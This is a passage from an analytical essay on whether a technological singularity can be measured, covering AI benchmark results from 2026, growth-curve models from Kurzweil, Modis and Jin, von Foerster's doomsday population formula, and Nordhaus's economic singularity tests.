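Averaging doesn't solve the problem, as one published attempt at a "formal metric" for the singularity illustrates. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems. They also chose seven AI milestones, from a 1996 theorem-proving program to Libratus, which beat professional poker players in 2017. For each ability, they started with a probability of 50% and used Bayes' rule to raise it for every relevant milestone, with input probabilities they chose themselves. They averaged the nine results to get 83%, which they took as the chance that AGI will come about.

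Six of the nine abilities ended at 92% or more. Initiative and the ability to overcome apparent contradictions stayed at 50%, and resolving ambiguous language reached only 60%. The average of 83% largely hides these gaps. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14%. A field with no achievements would have scored 50% under the original method. Neither the 83% nor the 14% measures how intelligent any existing machine is.

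### What the tests of 2026 measured

Eden left open whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. He wrote that critics dismissed each new capability as an insignificant use of existing technology, in systems that remained narrow, rigid and brittle. There is still no general proof, but progress on particular tests has become very hard to dismiss.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch AI then corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them (97.6%). It then solved the last problem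 that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer distinguish the best systems.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the early systems may have been slightly better than they looked. But errors in fewer than half the problems could hardly explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

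ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is much easier for people, who can solve every environment in it. Live Science describes the ARC-AGI tests as measuring whether AI can teach itself completely new skills, using only visual input, on problems that were not in its training. The best AI system scored 0.50% when the test came out in March (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). By 24 July the top score was 30.2%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

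On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it comes from a standard harness that doesn't favour any company. The harness behind the 99.9% had features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. Which figure matters depends on the threshold. Vinge counted a person with a computer as a candidate for superhuman intelligence, so anyone who applies his definition has little reason to exclude a model with good software around it. The lower figure is a better measure of how well the model itself copes with the unfamiliar.

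Humanity's Last Exam covers knowledge more broadly, with about 2,500 PhD-level questions from many subjects. According to Live Science, experts consider acing it necessary for AGI but not enough to show it. This seems right, since someone could know all 2,500 answers and still be unable to run a laboratory.

None of these tests can show that a machine "far surpasses" people. The problem is worse when two systems both get everything right, because their scores don't show which is better, or by how much. FrontierMath is already close to this limit. With only 43 problems, a single miss is compatible with a true failure rate on similar problems anywhere from under 1% to about 12%. A machine that fails once in 200 problems could easily get the same score as one that fails once in ten.

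The ceiling also differs between tests. On ARC-AGI-3 it is roughly what ordinary people can do, so a perfect score would mean that a machine had matched them at learning unfamiliar tasks. On FrontierMath it is what the people who wrote the problems could solve, because they had to know the answers. Examiners can write harder questions, but only ones they can answer themselves. Even METR's measure, the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task, becomes unreliable when testers run out of long tasks.

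CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, had already passed this point ten years ago. Eden wrote in 2016 that they had become increasingly hard for people to read and easy for computers. Machines were better than people at reading distorted letters, but this changed very little else.

### Ten tasks as a threshold

The bet between Marcus and Brundage replaces exam questions with work that people value. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, of which the last six are:

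- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases;
- reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language or in conversation with a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries;
- writing books of Pulitzer calibre, both fiction and non-fiction;
- writing screenplays of Oscar calibre;
- making paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre;
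- converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

The books, screenplays and discoveries have to come with little or no human involvement.

This is a much better operational threshold than "smarter than people". It has a deadline, and the two men disagreed enough to bet at odds of 10:1. But some of the tasks are much harder to grade than others. A lawyer can look up every case cited in a brief. Nobody can be certain that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs, though one crash is enough to prove that they do. Two juries might well disagree about whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre. Nobel prizes often come decades after the discovery, so judges at the end of 2027 would have to guess which recent results will last.

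One reader of the bet complained that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks require more than AGI, since almost no human can do even one of them. That objection is reasonable if AGI means AI that matches people in general. But Marcus is testing for a machine as good as the best human expert, and the tasks are fair by that standard.

The ten tasks still set a level some way below Good's. A machine that managed all of them would equal prizewinners in several fields at once, which no living person does, so it would have a strong claim to greater-than-human intelligence in Vinge's sense. But it might not write better than the best novelist or reason better than the best physicist, let alone far better. Ten tasks are also a small sample of "all the intellectual activities" of people, and Marcus says one could easily come up with many more.

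### Marking answers nobody could have written

The judges in the bet only have to recognise work as good as the best that people produce, but someone grading Good's machine would have to mark answers that no person could have written. This is routine wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors was very hard at the time, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them. Mathematicians can also check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Fable 5 helped to find by calculation, without knowing how anyone thought of it. Proof-checking software can check long arguments by going through a formal proof step by step, and many of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) came with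 formal proofs. A checked proof guarantees that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is worth having and whether its formal version matches what they meant.

Contests don't require the examiner to be good at the game. A beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's plan can still recognise checkmate. Contests even supply a unit of sorts. In the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

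E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points makes the player a 10-to-1 favourite, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 3,600 points would mean odds of a billion to one. Nobody could establish that by playing the two against each other, since the weaker side would need about a billion games to win once, but a chain of players of intermediate strength would do it. The scale has no ceiling except perfect play. It measures chess, of course, and not intelligence.

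In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to develop ways for the two to work together. Such teams would also make a good test of whether a machine far surpasses people. If an expert and a machine together beat the machine alone, the expert still contributes something the machine lacks. Once even the best expert adds nothing, or makes the team worse, the machine has clearly surpassed people in that field. The comparison would work just as well for diagnosing patients or planning experiments, as long as somebody can tell which side did better.

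Testing predictions is another way around the examiner's limits, because predictions can be checked against events. If a machine repeatedly forecast the results of new experiments better than any scientist, its superiority in that field would be clear even to people who didn't understand how it made the forecasts. The forecasts must be recorded beforehand, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck. Checking forecasts about the next decade would take years.

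These methods all need a result that doesn't depend on the examiner's opinion, and a screenplay or a moral argument has no such result. If a strongly superhuman mind wrote a play too subtle for any person to appreciate, people would give it the same mark as a bad play. They could therefore never confirm the whole of Good's definition, because it covers all intellectual activities, including those that people can judge only by taste.

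They could easily show that a machine fails it, however, because one activity at which some person still wins would be enough. A practical test would be a standing challenge in which anyone may name an activity and enter the best human competitor. GPT-6 Astra would already have lost, because it scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every environment. OpenAI could reply that Astra should be allowed to use its own harness, but then somebody would only have to name another activity.

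## Accelerating change and the shape of the curve

Kurzweil's definition relies on a trend, the acceleration of technological change, and doesn't require a machine to outperform people at any task. Anyone can compare that trend with data, but its shape is hard to determine because very different curves can look alike for years.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that any evolutionary process speeds itself up because each stage supplies the tools for building the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so the better ones arrive sooner. This feedback makes progress exponential. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this second feedback makes the rate of exponential growth rise too.

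Kurzweil applied the law to everything from the first cells to the internet. He estimated that the pace of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years at the 2001 pace. Doubling every decade gives nearly 15,000 years, so he presumably got the higher figure by assuming the doublings would speed up. The arithmetic is fine, but nobody can measure a "year of progress".

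Kurzweil's best data are on computing, which has a unit of measurement. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy on 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards.

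This trend is broader than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chips were the fifth technology in Kurzweil's series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

His 2005 book adds a chart of milestones in the history of the universe, such as the first multicellular life, stone tools, the printing press and the internet. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

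### Three growth equations

Whether such data point to a singularity depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows. Three equations cover the main cases. In each, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant.

- Exponential: dx/dt = kx
- Logistic: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)
- Hyperbolic: dx/dt = kxᵖ, with p above 1

On the exponential, x always grows by the same percentage. On the logistic, the term in brackets is close to 1 while x is small, so growth starts out nearly exponential. As x approaches the ceiling K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The hyperbolic equation is Sandberg's general formula in different letters. Its percentage growth rate is kxᵖ⁻¹, which rises as x rises, and x reaches infinity at the time

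t* = x₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

Rearranging the equation gives dt = dx/(kxᵖ), the time x takes to grow by a small amount dx. When p is above 1, these times shrink so quickly as x grows that the total time from x₀ to infinity is finite. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the total time is infinite, so x never becomes infinite.

Here are the three curves with x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year. The logistic has a ceiling of K = 10, and the hyperbolic curve has p = 2.

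| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.15 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 50 | 9.43 | 148 | – |

In year 2 the highest value is only about 5% above the lowest, so measurement errors of 10% would obscure the differences between the curves. In year 5 the exponential is only 6% above the logistic, but the hyperbolic curve is 21% above the exponential, which seems like enough to distinguish those two.

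But an analyst would have to estimate k from the same data. An exponential with k = 0.139 also rises from 1 to 2 in five years, and over that period it stays within about 6% of the hyperbolic curve. Someone with noisy data could easily choose the exponential and forecast a value of 4 for year 10, when the true curve reaches infinity. Early, noisy data also barely separate these two curves from the one that levels off.

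Doubling times distinguish growth curves better than totals do. They stay constant on an exponential curve, lengthen on a logistic curve and shorten on a hyperbolic curve. But they also shorten on some curves that never reach infinity, including Kurzweil's.

### Where 2045 comes from

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. He points out that the function 1/(1 − t) has a singular point at t = 1, whereas 2ᵗ has a finite value and slope at every time t. Many people who believe in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, like that of 2ᵗ.

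Kurzweil argues for something faster than 2ᵗ, but it has no singular point either. For the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, he fitted this formula to the computers of the twentieth century:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045, but never reaches zero. Kurzweil conceded this point long before Walsh made it, writing that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the break exists only from our limited point of view.

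No point on an exponential curve marks a date for the singularity. Kurzweil often refers to the curve's "knee", where it seems to shoot upwards, but the position of the knee depends on the graph's scale. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis drew one exponential on four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from year 70 to year 7.

The date comes instead from the billionfold threshold. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have to grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. If the doubling time stayed at one year, the threshold would be reached around 2062. Even from a starting figure a thousand times higher, which Kurzweil also gives, computing power would have to double every eight months. Exponential growth alone is therefore not enough to reach the threshold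 by 2045, because the doubling time also has to keep shrinking.

Kurzweil gets the speed-up from a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and people add to this knowledge at a speed proportional to the amount of computing they use. If spending on computers is constant, this gives the exponential equation, dW/dt = kW. If spending N grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and its solution is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has a slip in it and simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.)

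The model's weak point is N, because spending on computers can't outgrow the whole economy for ever. Once N levels off, the model returns to ordinary exponential growth. It also assumes that better chips don't become harder to invent.

Walsh's second objection is that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line. This hardly matters for calculations per second, which people can count, but it matters a great deal for intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Walsh disputed how the curve would behave, but he still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

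### The milestone chart

Modis, a critic of the milestone chart, collected the data behind it. He had gathered lists of turning points for two articles of his own, and Kurzweil reused them as 15 independent sources. Modis counts only 12 as independent. Of the other three, one consisted of Modis's own guesses, one came to him without dates, so he supplied them, and one was an average of 13 of the other lists. Even some of the independent data were weak, including a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis criticizes Kurzweil for never checking the data or estimating the errors, but doesn't accuse him of choosing milestones to suit his case.

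Modis also doubts whether the acceleration is real. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) he says this alone could explain why milestones cluster near the present. For example, someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet.

Modis grouped 302 dates into 28 milestones and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone followed by a gap half as long must bring twice as much change. He then fitted two curves to the amount of change, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of logistic growth.

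On the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. Infinitely many such gaps fit into a finite time, as do the doublings of an economy whose doubling time keeps halving. Change that grows exponentially with each milestone therefore grows hyperbolically over the years. This means the milestone chart, unlike the computing data, implies a mathematical singularity, but not in 2045. The exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. The logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after in 2078.

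In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis says that the exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. This is good evidence against extending the chart literally, since people would have noticed infinite change. It is much weaker evidence for the logistic. Modis had warned that the date of the infinity could easily be off by more than 20 years, and he decides what counts as a milestone, so someone who counted large language models as one would get a different result. The missing milestones are also not evidence against Kurzweil's date of 2045, because he derived it from computing.

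### S-curves on top of S-curves

Modis argues more broadly that nothing grows exponentially forever. He says every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. For example, cumulative US oil production looked exponential from 1859 to 1951, by which time Americans had extracted about a fifth of the eventual total, according to his fitted curve.

The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, even in excellent data. Modis calculates that an exponential exceeds the matching S-curve by 15%, enough for most people to notice, only when growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. Early fits can therefore be badly wrong. For example, Modis's S-curve for world population over two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, while the one he fitted to the twentieth century levels off at around nine billion.

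Kurzweil answered this argument in a 2001 essay, before Modis made it. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that when one approaches its limit, engineers switch to another, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He accepted that the exponential growth must end eventually, but thought it would not end in this century.

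Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential depends on their ceilings. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years. If each has ten times the ceiling of the last, the total grows about tenfold a decade, which is exponential. If the ceilings are all equal, the total rises in roughly a straight line. If each ceiling is half the last, the total levels off. Modis expects the total to level off sooner or later, because he thinks a series of small S-curves makes up a larger one with its own ceiling. His examples include the Italian railways, which grew in three waves.

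Neither account is easy to refute. Kurzweil can explain a slowdown by saying that the next technology hasn't arrived yet, and Modis can explain renewed growth by saying that a new S-curve has begun. Modis concluded from his own fits that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online. Even this miss doesn't refute his theory, because he had allowed for a new wave of growth after about a decade. Either view would be testable only if its defender said in advance how high the next S-curve will go, or when it will start.

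Modis proposed a firmer limit. He argued that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so by the time people notice an explosion, the ceiling is already close. In 2006 he allowed less than a hundredfold increase after the curve's knee, and concluded that the supercomputers in Kurzweil's forecast could reach no more than about 10²⁵ operations per second, far short of the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil thought possible. But computing is a counterexample. Computers were already changing banks, factories and offices in 1980, and on Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power per dollar rose about 27,000-fold in the next 20 years.

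### Fitting curves to the AI boom

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) made the most direct recent attempt to determine the shape of AI's growth. They fitted several curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The best fit was a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. On this fit, the current wave grows fastest in about 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040. Jin and colleagues concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

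The data can't support that conclusion because a count of systems doesn't measure what each system can do. If companies build fewer but much more capable systems, the count levels off while the technology speeds up. The cross-checks have the same problem. They use the number of AI papers on a preprint server, the number of internet users and the number of transistors in graphics chips. The last two may limit AI, but they don't measure it.

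The choice of curve is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as a curve fits the data more closely and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. For all AI systems together, the three S-curves scored 168.55 and a log-periodic power law scored 168.88. That power law, of the kind Johansen and Sornette used, accelerates towards a critical date at which it breaks down, with oscillations that quicken as the date approaches. On this score, the data hardly distinguish between a curve that levels off and one that heads for a singularity. The S-curves did have a much smaller average percentage error (3.4% against 15.4%), and their lead was clearer for academic systems alone.

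A single exponential fitted far worse than three S-curves, which Jin and colleagues take as a strong refutation of Kurzweil. But Kurzweil described a series of S-curves. The ceilings of the three waves are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The second is about four times the first and the third about 26 times the second, so the series has been accelerating. Jin and colleagues also expect a breakthrough to start a fourth wave before the third runs out. They differ from Kurzweil mainly because they stop their forecast at the end of the current wave.

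METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure much closer to ability, called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days based on data since 2024.

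If the measurements are sound, shortening doubling times rule out a single exponential. They fit a double exponential, a hyperbolic curve with p slightly above 1, or a switch from one exponential to a faster one. They don't fit a hyperbolic curve with p = 2, for which the doubling time is inversely proportional to the horizon. The horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the doubling time would have fallen from months to days.

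Later measurements slightly favour a one-off switch to a shorter doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both put the doubling time at about four months in 2026, so it may have stopped shrinking. The comparison is rough because the Institute's figure is based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

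METR's own chart can't settle the question at present. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the curve bends in either direction above that level, the chart won't show it. Even an infinite horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence, because a machine would only have to succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length to have one.

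The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has been steady since then. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months.

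On this index, progress sped up once and has since followed a nearly straight line. A curve that accelerates continuously should have steepened again by now. But Walsh's objection about scales matters most here, because over much the same period AI progress looks like a straight line in index points and an exponential in hours of work. Nobody knows whether ten points near the top of the index represent as much intelligence as ten points lower down. The index is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024 and has kept that pace since, but it can't show whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

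The steady pace doesn't refute the claim that AI's growth was fastest in 2024, even if we ignore the difference between counting systems and testing them. An S-curve is almost straight around its midpoint. On the curve that Jin and colleagues fitted to the current wave, growth in September 2026 would still be at about 94% of its top speed, and it wouldn't fall to half until about 2032.

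## Growth that reaches infinity at a date: population and the economy

Measures of AI ability cover only a few years and have no agreed unit. People are much easier to count, and population estimates go back two thousand years. World population has therefore provided the cleanest test so far of a claim that growth will reach infinity at a particular date.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They doubted that the logistic curve applied to human beings. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly leaves less for the others and population growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural obstacles. In that case the growth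 rate would rise with the population.

They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026 and was also von Foerster's birthday. On that day the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining years have passed. In Sandberg's general formula, this is the case where φ is about 2.

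The formula fit the estimates well, typically missing them by about 7%. The three calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, would have got the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own date a margin of 5.5 years.

Here is what the formula gives for the middle of each year, beside rounded United Nations estimates:

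| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 letter to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday, though current estimates put the two about level by then. By 2025 the formula's prediction was 16 times the actual population.

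Writers disagree about when the formula stopped fitting the population data. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, puts the break at about 1970, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts it at about 2000. Both dates are reasonable because the first reflects the growth rate and the second reflects the total population. Under the formula, population growth would have passed 2% a year in 1977 and 3% in 1993. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1977. The total took another 20 years to drop below the curve because it had started above it.

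Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have little more than two now. Fertility fell as incomes rose, more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became available. Scarcity doesn't explain much of the slowdown, since fertility fell first and furthest in rich countries, where food was most plentiful. *End of the world in 2026?* nevertheless attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources.

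*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the broken mechanism as a loop in which more people invented more technology, which supported more people. Once richer families stopped having more children, technology no longer produced additional inventors. On this account, the singularity was cancelled in about 1960, but AI might revive the loop by turning money into researchers without requiring more births.

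The failure refuted the extrapolation and its assumption that the old relation between population and growth would continue, but not the idea that more people produce more inventions. The 5.5-year margin of error covered scatter around the curve, and no such calculation can cover the chance that the curve will stop applying. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that moving the date of infinity to about 2100 and adjusting the exponent also gives a reasonably good fit.

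The three probably did not mean the infinity as a literal prediction. They hoped to intensify the debate about population control, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also ran the formula backwards and found that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They proposed cutting the average family to just above two children. The world has since come very close to that, so the extrapolation may have been a good warning even if it was a poor forecast.

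### From people to output

Economists can ask the same question about the world's output of goods and services, which could keep accelerating after population no longer does. The answer depends partly on which curve they choose.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that output has grown in a series of exponential modes, each much faster than the last. He estimated that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. The speed-ups were roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode could appear within a century.

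Growth in Hanson's account never reaches infinity, because each mode is exponential. But a series of ever faster exponentials can look much like one hyperbola, especially when the early data are poor. His evidence for the size of the next step is weak because it consists of only two earlier steps.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, supported the hyperbolic view with a stochastic model fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Larger economies tend to grow faster in the model, but random shocks can speed up or delay growth, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. An eventual explosion is practically certain if the model's equation holds. Roodman concluded from the infinity that the equation must fail at some point, and thought the more useful lesson was that growth may be unstable.

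Two weaknesses in the model make 2047 look early. First, it treats shocks as independent, but slow growth tends to persist for decades, and the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than the long-run pattern would suggest. Allowing for this could easily delay the explosion by decades. Second, nobody measured output in 5000 BC, and economic historians largely infer it from population, so the ancient part of Roodman's curve mostly repeats von Foerster's. If population drove the acceleration, the acceleration may have ended when population growth slowed.

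Kendiukhov leaves people and output aside and models AI alone. Let A be the level of AI and I the level of the human engineers who improve it. While people do the engineering, AI grows exponentially:

dA/dt = kIA

When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering, so A replaces I in the equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. In one illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed and assumes that this speed doubles every 18 months and that people start out 100 times ahead. Machines would then catch up after about ten years, and growth would reach infinity 2.2 years later, in about 2032.

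The date is very sensitive to two guesses, the brain's computing power and the exponent. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and each tenfold increase adds about five years. On the highest estimate, growth reaches infinity in about 2062. On the lowest, the supercomputers of 2020 had already overtaken people, so growth should have reached infinity by about 2022. If the exponent were 1.1 instead of 2, with the same speed of growth at the handover, the last stage would take about 22 years. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A, growth would never reach infinity.

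Kendiukhov writes that today's exponential growth is fully consistent with his model. It is, but it's also consistent with a model in which AI never takes over the engineering, so it doesn't support one over the other. He suggests looking for growth that bends upwards on a logarithmic chart. This should start before machines equal their engineers, because the handover to AI would probably be gradual.

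### Why substitution decides everything

The most thorough economic test is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2021. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) explains why faster computers needn't produce rapid economic growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but computation can't replace goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials.

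The result depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by increasing computing per worker by more than 10%, computing takes a growing share of their spending and the elasticity is above one. If they increase it by less than 10%, its share shrinks and the elasticity is below one.

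The difference is enormous. Take an economy with a fixed number of workers, where capital earns 40% of income, and make capital a thousand times more productive:

| Elasticity | Output rises by a factor of | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 16 | None |
| 1.25 | 51 | None |

At 0.5, workers become the bottleneck, and better computers soon make no difference. At 1.25, the economy can keep replacing them.

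Nordhaus builds this into a standard growth model. Output is Y = F(AK, L), where K is capital, A its productivity and L labour. People save a constant share s of output and invest it in more capital. If A grows at a steady rate h and the elasticity is above one, labour eventually ceases to matter and output becomes proportional to AK. From then on the growth rate g is

g(t) = h + (sY₀/K₀)·e^(ht)

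where Y₀ and K₀ are output and capital at the start of this stage. The second term rises because information capital helps to produce more information capital, which is itself improving. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital improving by 10% a year, growth went off the chart after about 70 years. Wages exploded too. Capital took almost the whole cake, but the cake grew so fast that even the workers' crumbs were growing by 200% a year by year 80.

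In Nordhaus's model, output follows something like Kurzweil's double exponential, so it doesn't reach infinity at any date. He calls it a singularity because growth has no upper bound, and for practical purposes he counts the singularity as reached when the economy grows by 20% a year. This threshold makes his definition one of the few that are operational.

### Seven tests

The final version contains seven tests, one of consumer demand and six of production. According to Futurism, the economy passed two of them. The figures below come mainly from the 2017 draft and concern the United States.

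| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Across 89 categories since 1929, that share slipped slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
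| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Outside computing, they fell fairly slowly | Negative |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | It does, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed | Negative |

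The demand test is the least important because, even if consumers switched to information goods, total growth would rise only to the growth rate of the information sector. Growth could rise without limit only with substitution in production.

Even the two positive results put the singularity far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent rate of increase, the share would pass 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Nordhaus (2021) kept the earlier drafts' conclusion that the singularity is not near.

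In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus also tried to measure the elasticity between labour and capital directly. His estimates were close to one, and he couldn't tell whether the true figure was above or below it. The theory's predictions depend on which side of one it falls.

Nordhaus took seriously the complaint that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was exploding but nobody knew how to measure it. Nordhaus replied that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should show unexplained gains. Up to 2014, those industries showed no broad acceleration.

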